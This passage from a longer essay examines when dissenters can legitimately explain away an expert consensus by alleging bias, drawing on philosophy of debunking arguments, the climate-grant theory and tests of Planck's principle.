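| Flaw in the study | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
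| Reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant, and the last two criticisms had no significant effect. So an allegation that the scientist had a reason to be biased did about as much damage as fraud or a flaw in the evidence.

Participants had no other information, so it was reasonable for them to trust a paid consultant less. But a missing control group is a defect in the evidence, while a consultancy fee is only a reason to suspect a defect. The fee is also much easier to find, because finding it takes no knowledge of cancer research. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege widespread conflicts of interest in biomedicine.

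### Bulverism

In the 1940s, the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis invented a character named Ezekiel Bulver to make fun of this kind of argument. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never has to refute anyone. He can assume that his opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining the error. Lewis called this method Bulverism.

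C. S. Lewis argued that a critic should show that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. Suppose a man works out that he has a large balance at the bank, and someone suspects wishful thinking. Studying the man's psychology won't show whether the money is there. The critic has to check the sums, and it makes sense to ask whether wishful thinking caused a mistake only if the sums are wrong. Lewis noted that both sides in a dispute can play Bulver's game, which is to assume that an opponent is wrong and then explain the error. Socialists can dismiss capitalists' economics because capitalists profit from capitalism, and capitalists can dismiss socialists' economics in the same way. Experts can do it too, for instance by attributing a dissenter's view to a love of attention.

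His rule works best when the critic can check the claim directly. An outsider who can't assess the evidence about chocolate can reasonably consider dieticians' sources of income when deciding how much to trust them. This becomes Bulverism when the outsider assumes that the dieticians are wrong and then uses their income as a reason to think so. The dietician would make the same mistake if she defended her claim about chocolate by citing the 51% probability of the candy-money theory, because her certainty about that claim is what raised the probability to 51%.

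Gregory Lewis, who defends epistemic modesty, writes that "most crackpots have a persecution narrative" to explain why the mainstream doesn't recognize them. He adds that promoters of complementary medicine are among the harshest critics of the medical establishment. Having an explanation for the experts' errors may therefore not distinguish someone from a crackpot.

Such a story is weak evidence that a dissenter is right. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 people who reject a consensus are right, and that all 5 can explain the experts' error, but so can 90% of the other 95. About 91 of the 100 then have an explanation, and 5 of those 91 are right. Learning that a dissenter has an explanation therefore raises the chance that they are right from 5% to only about 5.5%. The chance would rise much more only if the explanation had a feature that is rarer in mistaken dissenters' explanations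 than in correct ones.

### How an error theory becomes unfalsifiable

An explanation that is testable at first can become untestable as its defender answers objections. Suppose the dietician claims that candy makers are secretly paying her colleagues to say chocolate is safe.

1. Her colleagues deny it. She replies that people who had taken the money would say the same.
2. Auditors examine their accounts and find no payments. She concludes that the candy makers have hidden them well.
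3. A toxicologist with no connection to the profession defends its view of chocolate. She decides that the industry has captured toxicology too.
4. One colleague comes over to her side. She calls him the only honest dietician she knows, and doesn't ask whether he has interests of his own.

Any of these replies could be correct, but if she would give them whether or not her theory was true, no evidence can count against it.

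She would be wrong to go further and treat the denials as proof. Under probability theory, her probability for the bribery theory before her colleagues answer must equal the average of what it would be after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose she thinks the theory is 5% likely and is 95% sure that they will deny it. If a denial raised the theory to 10%, denials alone would contribute 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%, to the average, which is more than 5%. A denial could raise it to 5.3% at most, and only if a confession would prove the theory false. Since guilty people are somewhat more likely to confess than innocent ones, a denial should slightly lower it.

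The audit should matter more. If it had an 80% chance of finding any payments that existed, a clean result cuts the theory's probability from 5% to about 1%. The 20% chance that the audit would miss payments already includes the possibility that they were hidden, which she may raise in reply.

A leader can also prepare followers for criticism before they hear it. In *Evidential Preemption*, the philosopher Endre Begby discusses speakers who make a claim and warn their listeners that they will soon meet evidence against it. The speaker implies that this evidence is misleading or that the claim already accounts for it. Listeners who trust the speaker then have little reason to change their minds when they see the evidence. Begby argues that manipulative speakers can exploit this, though their listeners may be responding reasonably to someone they have reason to trust.

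Honest people give such warnings too. A pediatrician may tell new parents that they will see claims online that vaccines cause autism, and that researchers have investigated these claims and found them false. The difference is whether the speaker deserves the trust. The dietician's followers may be impressed when the profession attacks her as she predicted, but almost anyone could have predicted the attack, whether or not she was right about chocolate.

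In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), the philosopher Brian Keeley thinks it is sometimes reasonable to discount contrary evidence. Neutrinos are merely hard to detect, but conspirators try to avoid detection, and real ones, such as those behind Watergate, have lied to investigators. He thinks many conspiracy theories go wrong because they come to require too much distrust. As evidence for the conspiracy fails to turn up, believers have to suspect more and more people of taking part or covering it up. Eventually they distrust so many people and institutions that they have little reason to believe anything they haven't seen for themselves.

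The dietician would reach this point fairly soon. Her own case against chocolate relies on hospital records, laboratories and journals. If candy makers can corrupt everyone responsible for these, her evidence is no more trustworthy than her colleagues'.

An error theory doesn't have to involve a conspiracy. Thousands of dieticians could separately absorb the same bias from their training. But each time someone with different training reaches the same conclusion as the dieticians, the dissenter has to find another bias to explain it, so the distrust can spread much as it does in a conspiracy theory.

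### Do climate scientists agree in order to win grants?

Some people who reject the consensus on human-caused warming say that climate scientists support it because it brings in grants. The incentive is real, since many researchers need grants to pay for staff and equipment, and some for their own salaries. This explanation can also be tested. If grants produce the agreement, it should be weaker among scientists who don't need them, and scientists working for companies that stand to lose from climate policy should tend to reject the consensus. The idea should have caught on only after it began to attract funding. And if scientists would say that the planet was warming whether or not it was, their forecasts should match later temperatures only by chance.

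The idea that adding carbon dioxide to the air warms the Earth is much older than the grants for studying it. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. Today's best estimate is about three. In 1938, Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, argued that emissions from burning fuel were already raising temperatures. These two cases show that people could reach the central idea of the later consensus without a grant to protect, though they don't explain the consensus itself, since most scientists were not convinced at the time.

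Oil company scientists provide a better test of the theory that climate scientists exaggerate warming to win grants. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. The forecasts averaged 0.2°C of warming per decade, about the same as those from universities and governments. By the researchers' measure, between 63% and 83% of them accurately predicted the warming that followed. Exxon's scientists had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate, and the theory about grants can't explain why their forecasts were accurate.

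The physicist Richard Muller had publicly criticized earlier climate research before he set up a project to re-examine the world's temperature records. A foundation run by Charles Koch, whose company has large interests in oil, paid for some of the work. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely responsible.

A defender of the grant theory could answer each of these points. Exxon's scientists had trained at the same universities as everyone else, Muller may have wanted publicity, and government scientists might have altered the thermometer records. But satellite measurements also show warming, and the best-known satellite record in the United States comes from John Christy and Roy Spencer, two prominent critics of mainstream climate forecasts. To keep the theory, its defender would now have to distrust an oil company's researchers, a project with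 Koch money and two leading skeptics, which is the kind of spreading distrust Keeley describes.

The evidence above doesn't rule out a more modest version of the theory. Grants could influence which questions climate scientists study, or encourage them to make their results sound more alarming in applications and press releases. But that version doesn't explain why about 97% of climate scientists think that humans are warming the planet.

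## Does showing where a belief came from discredit it?

Even if grants did explain why climate scientists believe in human-caused warming, someone could object that this has no bearing on whether humans are warming the planet. The "genetic fallacy" is rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without examining the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of a medical theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to hold this against those views. A critic has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave.

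But the origin of a belief sometimes matters. If a woman decides what to believe by tossing a coin, her belief is unjustified, because the toss has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls such a process off track. Most off-track influences are less random than a coin toss. A doting mother, for instance, may admire whatever her son does, and would admire the opposite just as much.

The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) explains that he believes a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. That memory is a large part of what causes his belief, and it is also his evidence. Similarly, it would be odd to criticize dieticians for thinking chocolate is safe "only because" of their trials, since the trials are their evidence.

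### The form of a debunking argument

Kahane sets out debunking arguments like this:

1. Causal premise: X explains why a person believes p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief in p is unjustified.

Philosophers argue this way about morality, mathematics, color, religion and much else. According to Korman's *Debunking arguments*, these arguments all move from a claim about what does or doesn't explain our mental states to a negative assessment of those states. In the dieticians' case, the claim could be that candy makers' money explains their belief that chocolate doesn't cause schizophrenia.

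The argument works only if nothing that tracks the truth also helped cause the belief. Finding an off-track cause is not enough to establish the causal premise, because a full explanation of any belief includes causes that have nothing to do with the truth. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, if candy makers paid for a research institute, their money might explain why dieticians studied chocolate, while the studies explain what they concluded.

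People may also start holding a belief for one reason and keep holding it for another. Suppose a candy maker bribed the founders of dietetics to call chocolate harmless, and their students later ran honest trials and found no danger. The bribes would explain how the belief began, but not why dieticians hold it now. Kahane calls this post hoc justification, and contrasts it with post hoc rationalization, in which influences that don't track the truth shape the later reasons too. To find out which happened, a dissenter would have to look at the trials, or at least at who ran them. The dissenter's account of what caused the belief must also be true of most of the profession. If six prominent dieticians took money, that would explain only their own opinions, unless the others copied them.

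The epistemic premise can fail because many biases, probably including those created by candy companies' money, weaken people's response to evidence without eliminating it. Other causes only look off track. For example, dieticians hold most of their beliefs about vitamins because of their training, but training is how people learn about vitamins.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the belief is currently unjustified, and someone might still be able to justify it. Dieticians, for example, could believe something for bad reasons even though the journals contain good reasons to believe it.

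A remark by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Kahane quotes, comes closer to what a dissenter can hope to show about a consensus. People commonly prefer a severe pain in the past to a milder one in the future. Parfit thought this preference irrational and observed that it has an obvious evolutionary explanation. In his view, the explanation leaves open whether the preference is justified, but it defeats the argument that it must be justified because everyone has it, since everyone would have it whether or not it was justified. Similarly, a successful error theory about dieticians leaves open whether their shared view is right, but defeats the argument that it must be right because they agree on it.

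Kahane thinks this is too weak for beliefs that rest on intuition alone, since discrediting the intuition may leave them with no support. One of his examples, from Tim Mulgan, concerns Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give people any pleasant experiences they wanted. Philosophers generally think the thought experiment refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well. Mulgan points out that many undergraduates are unconvinced, and that few of them reach graduate school, let alone become professional philosophers.

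The philosophers' agreement may therefore partly reflect who stayed in the field. This discredits the agreement to the extent that the people who left were as likely to be right as the people who stayed. Mathematics departments also lose students who can't see why a proof works, but that is no reason to doubt the theorems, because those students were less likely to be right about them.

### When a cause should worry the believer

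In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, essentially on a whim. He later realized that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it. An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true because of its meaning alone. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he seemed to accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it sound.

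In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when learning where a belief came from should change someone's mind. She calls an influence irrelevant if it has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Some irrelevant influences clearly give us reason to doubt a belief, as when we learn that a hypnotist gave it to us. But they can't all be reasons for doubt, because all our beliefs have such influences and we would have to doubt everything.

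She illustrates the difference with an experiment. A woman watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and becomes convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell her that the video shown to half the participants contained hidden cues that primed them to read the data that way. All the primed participants were convinced. The experimenters won't say which group she was in.

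Vavova thinks the participant should now be less confident that pet therapy works. The participant can't argue that because pet therapy works, she must have been lucky enough to avoid the priming. An experimenter could reasonably say "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" because for the experimenter priming is only a remote possibility, but for the participant the chance is about 50%. Similarly, a friend's remark over coffee that we might all be brains in vats gives you no new reason to worry, but you would have one if the friend confessed to tossing a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat.

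Some invented figures show how much confidence the participant should lose. Suppose she began by thinking that pet therapy was as likely to work as not. Unprimed people find such data convincing 90% of the time if the therapy works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, while primed people always find it convincing. If she knew she was unprimed, being convinced should raise her confidence that the therapy works to 90%. If there was an even chance that she was primed, it should raise her confidence only to 63%. Her reading of the data is still some evidence for the therapy, because she may have been unprimed.

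Vavova holds that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. By "independent" she means roughly what Christensen does. Cohen plausibly has such a reason. He thought the two schools equally good at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford didn't change his mind about that. Since the schools produced opposite beliefs, at least one was leading its students into error, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard.

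White suspects that worries of this kind are really about disagreement. Vavova reports that he imagines a Harvard with no graduate students, which would have turned them against the distinction if it had any. White thinks Cohen should still worry, but only because the imagined students show that able philosophers can make a strong case for the other side. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but a person who learned of the brainwashing would have good reason to doubt the belief. If she is right, an error theory can count against a unanimous profession as well as a divided one.

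Her test makes a popular complaint about experts look weak. The complaint is that dieticians, for example, would believe something else if their profession had taught them something else. But the same is true of astronomers, who would hold different beliefs if they had trained as astrologers. The complaint shows only that the dieticians' training could have misled them. It would be more serious if nearly all dieticians from one school called chocolate harmless, nearly all from another called it dangerous, and neither school had the better record.

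Many real cases fall between these. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) calls them gray cases, in which learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that the discovery can still give people a practical reason to address the worry. If a candy maker sponsored half of a profession's conferences, that might justify an independent review of the chocolate studies even if it didn't justify rejecting their results.

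### Do well-founded beliefs need social explanations?

A similar dispute divides people who study the history of science. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that historians should look for social causes of a belief only when good reasons fail to explain it. If astronomers accepted elliptical orbits because the observations supported them, a historian doesn't need to ask whose interests the belief served. That question would make more sense for phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character.

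The sociologist David Bloor had defended the opposite approach a year earlier, in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). His "strong programme" for the sociology of science included a principle of symmetry, that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs. The astronomers who were right also had teachers, patrons and rivals, and a historian who mentions these only when scientists go wrong makes success seem to need no explanation. Laudan objected mainly to treating well-reasoned and badly reasoned beliefs alike. Both have causes, but weighing the evidence is a very different cause from wanting to please a patron.

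Under Laudan's rule, a dissenter may offer an error theory only after showing that the experts' reasons are too poor to explain their belief. C. S. Lewis similarly wanted critics to check someone's sums before diagnosing wishful thinking. An outsider who can't judge the experts' reasons can't meet this requirement, and a dissenter who judges them by the arguments in dispute violates Independence.

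Bloor's principle lets the dissenter look for social causes of the experts' belief straight away, but finding them proves little about whether the experts are wrong. If all scientific beliefs have social causes, having such causes doesn't distinguish the experts' belief from the dissenter's. Bloor himself rejected the idea that a belief with a social cause must be mistaken.

The historian Paul Forman argued in 1971 that after the First World War, many German physicists gave up strict causality before they had good scientific reasons to, partly because the educated public had become hostile to mechanistic science. Other historians dispute this. But even if Forman was right, quantum mechanics soon gave physicists much better reasons to doubt strict causality, and the earlier motive doesn't weaken those reasons.

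An error theorist can accept symmetry and still separate harmful causes of belief from harmless ones by asking whether a cause would have led the experts to the same answer even if the truth had been different. Bribery and rivalry between laboratories are both social causes, but rivalry makes a false result harder to maintain because rivals want to find each other's mistakes.

### How hard is it to know that an opponent is biased?

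Someone in the middle of a dispute may be badly placed to answer that question. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines four ways of reaching the conclusion that an opponent is biased:

- Dogmatic dismissal: I am right, and my opponent has the same evidence and ability, so bias must explain the mistake.
- Compelling evidence: the evidence permits only one view, my opponent has that evidence and rejects the view, and bias is the best explanation.
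- Biasing factor: something about my opponent tends to distort judgments of this kind, and I know of nothing that counteracts it.
- Self-exculpation: bias has misled one of us, and I am not biased.

Ballantyne rejects dogmatic dismissal because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, however expert. Appealing to compelling evidence may work against the Flat Earth Society, but he thinks few of the disputes we care about are so one-sided. That appeal is especially awkward for a dissenter, who would be claiming that the evidence permits only one view when most experts hold another.

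Looking for a biasing factor is more promising. Such a factor explains why a listener may discount what Aksel's father says about Aksel's playing. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is a professional judge of school music contests, specially trained to avoid favoritism, being Aksel's father is no longer enough to show that he is biased. Ballantyne calls the training an enlightening factor, and doubts that people usually look for such factors in those who disagree with them. A dissenter who lists the dieticians' sponsors should also find out whether the dieticians publish their methods before a trial begins, or let outsiders analyze the data.

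The philosopher Richard Fumerton writes that he thinks he has more self-knowledge than a great many other academics, and that this lets him discount some of their disagreement. Ballantyne answers that, because of the bias blind spot, Fumerton's impression of his own neutrality is poor evidence that he is neutral. A pilot who may be short of oxygen can check a meter, but a similar instrument for bias is hard to find. Some recommend arguing against one's own first judgment, but people who try hard at this often become more convinced that they were right.

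We can also misjudge our opponents, because people tend to explain others' behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances. We may think a cyclist who crashes is reckless, when he usually rides well and was hurrying to an appointment. A dissenter can likewise blame a dietician's character when she declines to debate chocolate, though she may have patients to see.

Ballantyne concludes that people who know these findings are often unreasonable to debunk an opponent, and that people should therefore be less confident in many of their controversial views. He allows for easy cases, such as Aksel's father and climate scientists sponsored by the oil industry. The second case is harder than he suggests, because Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming accurately, and it would have been a mistake to dismiss their forecasts because Exxon paid for them.

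His argument works best against judgments of bias that people make by reflection alone. A dissenter who had compared a hundred trials funded by candy makers with a hundred that were not would rely much less on self-knowledge.

### If the field is warped, is the dissenter?

A dissenter who does have evidence of widespread bias faces another problem if she trained in the same field. Frances raises this problem for E4, the explanation that some prejudice or selection effect has badly distorted the field's reading of the evidence. He imagines ten philosophers who each hold five minority views, 30 different views in all. He supposes that E4 is true of 15 of those views, so the evidence favors them and the profession has misread it. This looks like good news for the ten.

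But a profession that makes such a large mistake 15 times is terrible at judging evidence, and the ten are average members of it. Frances asks how they could have judged the evidence well when nearly everyone around them judged it so badly. He concludes that the more often E4 is true, the less often minority views can be reasonable.

Whether those views are true is a separate question. Suppose dieticians face many yes-or-no questions. On ordinary questions, 80% of them get the right answer, but on warped questions only 20% do. Dissenters from the majority are then right only on warped questions. If one question in ten is warped, dissenters are right 10% of the time. If half are, dissenters are right half the time, but so are the majority and the average dietician. A dietician who argues that her profession is rotten can reduce its consensus to the reliability of a coin toss, but she had the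 same training, so her own judgment is no more reliable. If more than half the questions were warped, a minority view would be the better bet, but only because the profession was usually wrong, not because the dissenter had read the evidence well.

This is a strong objection to dissenters who say that their whole field is corrupt. It is weaker against those who allege bias on a single question. Candy money might distort only what dieticians think about chocolate, and a dietician who never took any could say that she has the profession's skills without its bias on this question. She would still need evidence that the money explains why her colleagues disagree with her. Frances thinks that in most realistic cases such evidence must go beyond the dissenter's own belief and the fact that others reject it.

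### Can an outsider escape the bias?

Someone outside the profession may avoid the influence that biased it, but who can help depends on what that influence was. If it was money, a dietician who wasn't paid is independent enough. If dieticians all learn a faulty way of designing trials, a statistician may be more likely to notice. If the concern is that the profession drives out people with certain opinions, surveying students on the first day of training and again at the end would show whether those people changed their minds or left, although a change of mind could come from either learning or indoctrination.

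Outsiders have this independence, but they know less about the field. A statistician may not know that people in the early stages of schizophrenia often change what they eat, so he could mistake eating chocolate for a cause of the illness when it is an effect. If he learns this from the dieticians' textbooks, he may also absorb some of their bias.

He has influences too. People who study chocolate and schizophrenia in their spare time are not a random sample of the public, and one may have started because his brother fell ill after years of eating candy bars. Vavova's principle applies to him as much as to the dieticians. Even if he has never taken money from a candy maker, he should be less confident if he has good independent reason to think that grief has made him too ready to find something to blame.

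Ballantyne suggests recusal as a model, as when journal editors and college deans step aside from decisions in which they have a stake. He isn't sure how a thinker could do the same in a dispute about what to believe. It seems possible in some disputes. The dietician and her critics could give the data to analysts whom neither side chose, with chocolate labeled only as "food A". The analysts could then hardly favor or fear the candy industry, though badly collected data could still mislead them.

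### What is left when the experts' support is gone

Even a dissenter who overcomes all these difficulties has not shown that the experts' claim is false. Kahane describes debunking arguments as purely negative and notes that there may also be one against the opposite belief.

Kahane gives an example from ethics. The philosopher Peter Singer, a utilitarian, suggests that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Nietzsche also thought that Christianity had distorted Western morality, but he would have counted Singer's utilitarianism among the distortions. Kahane says that anyone who uses such an explanation against an opponent should at least first check that the same influence, or a similar one, didn't shape their own view.

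Error theories help some dissenters much more than others, because a successful debunking only restores the odds from before the experts spoke. Suppose experts endorse a supplement that is said to prevent dementia, and a critic proves that the manufacturer bought their endorsement. If only 2% of such supplements work and there is no other evidence, the critic is 98% likely to be right that this one doesn't. The dietician, however, is making the surprising claim herself. If claims that a common food causes a serious mental illness are true one time in 500, then even after she discredits her whole profession, she still has only a one in 500 chance of being right from the viewpoint of someone who hasn't seen her research.

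## What separates a credible error theory from an ad hoc one?

A story that discredits the experts helps a dissenter only if it is true, and anyone can invent one in a few minutes. Philosophers call an explanation ad hoc if someone adopts it only to save a belief from contrary evidence and it has no support of its own. An explanation can save a belief without being ad hoc.

In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. Urbain Le Verrier saved the laws by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. This was more than an excuse because he also calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Observers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist.

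Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), allowed scientists to protect a theory with an extra assumption only if it made the whole system more testable. Le Verrier's two planets, Neptune and Vulcan, both meet this condition because each gave astronomers somewhere to look. Le Verrier would have broken Popper's rule if he had added, after the searches failed, that Vulcan was invisible. In 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed a stricter standard, under which the assumption must predict something new and some of its new predictions must come true. Only Neptune met this standard, although Vulcan was a respectable idea in 1859.

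These standards are hard to turn into strict rules. Photographs of the 1919 solar eclipse were meant to show whether the Sun bends starlight as much as Einstein predicted or only about half as much, as Newtonian physics suggested. One telescope in Brazil gave roughly the Newtonian figure, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington dismissed its photographs. Strevens argues in *The Knowledge Machine* that Eddington broke no objective rule of science, because no such rules exist.

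Even so, some reasons for dismissing data are better than others. The astronomers in Brazil had noted that the telescope was out of focus before anyone measured how far the stars had shifted. They blamed the Sun's heat. Eddington therefore had a reason to distrust the photographs besides disliking the result. When the photographs were remeasured in 1979, they gave a figure close to Einstein's prediction.

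### Why predictions usually count for more

A dissenter designs an error theory to explain why the experts reject their claim, so the rejection is weak evidence that the theory is true. The theory gains more support if it correctly predicts something the dissenter didn't already know.

Suppose the dietician can think of 20 things that might have misled her colleagues, such as candy makers' money, a bad textbook or a domineering professor. Each would leave a pattern in the profession, and each pattern has a 10% chance of appearing by luck. If she names one cause in advance and its pattern then appears, the likelihood ratio is 10, because the pattern was certain if the cause was at work and had a 10% chance otherwise. If she instead looks at the profession first and then picks a cause that fits, she has an 88% chance of finding one even if none of the 20 is real. For a listener who knows only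 that she found a theory that fits, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

Whether a theory came before or after the facts it explains matters because it indicates how much freedom the theorist had to fit the theory to them. Facts that were already known can still be excellent evidence if the theorist had no such freedom. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for more than half a century when Einstein explained it in 1915, but the orbit still strongly supported general relativity because the theory contained no quantity he could have adjusted to get the right answer.

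### Six tests

The following six tests combine ideas about debunking, disagreement and the testing of theories. No single author proposes all six, and an error theory that passes them all could still be false.

1. Is there evidence for the distorting cause that doesn't come from the disagreement itself?
2. Is the cause strong enough to produce this much agreement?
3. Would it push the experts towards the particular error they are supposed to have made?
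4. Do experts who are less exposed to it disagree with the consensus more often?
5. Does it spare the dissenter?
6. Could any observation refute it?

The demand for separate evidence comes from Christensen's Independence principle and from Frances. A dietician meets this demand if the minutes of a guideline committee show that its chairman twice removed a worrying chocolate study from the agenda, but not if she infers from her colleagues' disbelief that someone suppressed the evidence. Laypeople can often find such evidence. Solomon argues in *Scientific consensus needs dissent* that they can and should examine how experts reached a consensus, and that trusting experts depends on their integrity as well as their knowledge.

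The strength of a bias matters because a real bias may be too weak to have the effect the dissenter claims. Requiring sufficient strength is a stricter version of Kahane's requirement that the alleged cause actually explain the belief. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat 2017) develops a theory of professions in which people who have already been promoted decide who joins them, and favor candidates who share their beliefs. It compares this favoritism to the behavior of beetles, which are more prone to eat the eggs of other species than their own. Such favoritism may prevent a science from ever settling on the truth.

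Whether favoritism can sustain a false consensus depends on how strong it is, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of a profession's senior members and 10% of its candidates hold a true theory, while the rest hold a false one. One randomly chosen senior member judges each candidate. Because the evidence favors the true theory, its supporters do better work, which doubles their chance of promotion. But if judges are three times as likely to promote someone who agrees with them, only about 9% of the newly promoted will hold the true theory, and it will slowly die out. If judges are only one and a half times as likely to do so, the figure rises to 14% and the true theory spreads. Favoritism is real in both professions, but a dissenter who alleges it passes this test only in the first.

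It is easy to forget that an error theory must explain the direction of the error. Hanson's complaint that broken institutions don't show which of several experts is right applies here. In the late 19th century, physicists thought the Earth was at least 25 million and perhaps 100 million years old, while geologists and evolutionists thought it was hundreds of millions of years old. The physicists' leader, Lord Kelvin, had calculated how long the planet would take to cool. In 1895 the engineer John Perry pointed out that if heat moved more easily deep inside the Earth than Kelvin had assumed, the planet could be far older. Perry's explanation passes because the mistake he described would make the Earth seem too young. A geologist's explanation that physicists were arrogant would fail, because arrogance might explain why they were so sure of their figure but could as easily have made it too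 high.

Anyone looking for a pattern inside the field has to decide what to count. Hull gives an example from biology in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*. Among living animals, there is about one warm-blooded predator for every 50 prey, but about one cold-blooded predator for every five, a difference so large that even a patchy fossil record might show whether dinosaurs were warm-blooded. Biologists can raise plenty of objections to this test, but Hull thinks the only way to get better measurements is to start with rough ones, and that people who make claims about scientists should accept rough measurements too.

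The dietician could test her theory by comparing countries where candy makers may sponsor dieticians with countries that ban it. Her theory passes if 75% of dieticians reject her claim where sponsorship is legal and 40% do where it is banned. It fails if 71% reject the claim in both, just as the grant theory of climate science failed when Exxon's scientists made much the same forecasts as other scientists. Comparing individual dieticians would be less convincing, because those who turn down sponsorship may have already distrusted the industry.

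If a dietician thinks sponsorship led her colleagues into error, that explanation doesn't apply to her as long as she never accepted any. But if she blames a textbook that everyone in the profession studied, it applies to her too, unless she has since learned the subject from another source.

Finally, a theory must rule something out. *Darwin and the scientific method* says that any scientific hypothesis must be consistent with some possible observations not yet made and inconsistent with others. The dietician meets this requirement if she says she will give up the bribery theory if an audit finds no payments, but not if she has an answer ready for any result. Theories can also become irrefutable because their defenders weaken them. Hull points out that the sociologist Harry Collins wrote in one place that sociologists must treat the natural world as though it "in no way constrains" what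 people believe, and in another that it has a small or nonexistent role. A few examples could refute the first claim, but only a systematic study could test the second. Similarly, "industry money decided the profession's view" may become "dieticians are more influenced than they realize", which is probably true but explains very little.

### "How are you better?"

Gregory Lewis puts the question of whether the cause spares the dissenter more broadly. He asks debunkers "How are you better?" and describes four ways in which they can fail to answer it:

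- They remove only one of the experts' advantages. Suppose economists forecast badly. Unless the critic forecasts better, this merely makes them equal in that respect, and the economists still know more economics.
- The criticism applies to them too, as with amateur economists who share the professionals' ideological biases.
- The criticism applies only to the experts, but they are still better judges overall. The pressure to publish may distort academic philosophy, for instance, but philosophers may still judge arguments better than a well-read layperson who is free of that pressure.
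- The critic really is better than those experts, but another group is better than the critic. Even if academic philosophers' views on consciousness are worthless, there are intelligent people outside universities who have thought about it for a long time. If they don't share the critic's confidence, Lewis thinks the critic should give it up.

The third failure is probably the easiest to overlook. Suppose commercial pressure cuts dieticians' accuracy on some type of question from 80% to 70%, and an independent amateur is right 60% of the time. The amateur has found a genuine bias but should still defer to the dieticians, who are still more accurate. Lewis is especially suspicious of debunkings so sweeping that they leave the critic with no equals. He compares such critics to Moses coming down from Mount Sinai with the word of God.

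His question is a little too demanding, though. A dissenter with good first-order evidence only needs the experts' opinion to count for less than that evidence, and a partial debunking may be enough for that. She doesn't have to be a better judge than they are. The fourth failure also depends on the second group having formed its opinion independently. If intelligent outsiders learned about consciousness mainly from the philosophers' books, discrediting the philosophers also discredits the outsiders to some extent.

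### Do older scientists block new ideas?

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because it persuades those opponents. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". It appeals to dissenters as an error theory because it suggests that senior experts reject new ideas out of attachment to old ones. In *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, Mercier notes that Thomas Kuhn supplied a motive, since established scientists have an incentive to resist a theory that would make them throw away their life's work. Unlike most error theories, this one has been seriously tested several times.

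Planck's own career is a poor example of his principle. He was complaining about the reception of his early work on heat, which seems to have won general acceptance within little more than ten years. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was 14 years older than Planck, and Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older. The acceptance of quantum theory, which Planck began, didn't depend on opponents dying either. According to Edge's *Science Advances By Funerals*, physicists soon took it seriously because a surprising experimental result had made it necessary.

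In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle by studying how British scientists responded to the theory of evolution in the ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among the large majority who had come to accept evolution by 1869, older scientists did so as quickly as younger ones. But the few who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes the study as following the written opinions of 78 scientists, but slightly overstates the result in saying that age had no influence.

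The sociologist Peter Messeri found an even less convenient result in 1988, when he examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists during the rise of plate tectonics. Those who had accepted by 1963 that continents move, while most of their colleagues still rejected the idea, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. The gap began to narrow only around 1966, when opinion shifted, and then it reversed. Messeri argues that supporting an unpopular theory can ruin a young scientist's career, while a senior scientist can take the risk. If he is right, agreement in a field of mostly young scientists may be more suspect than agreement in a field of older ones.

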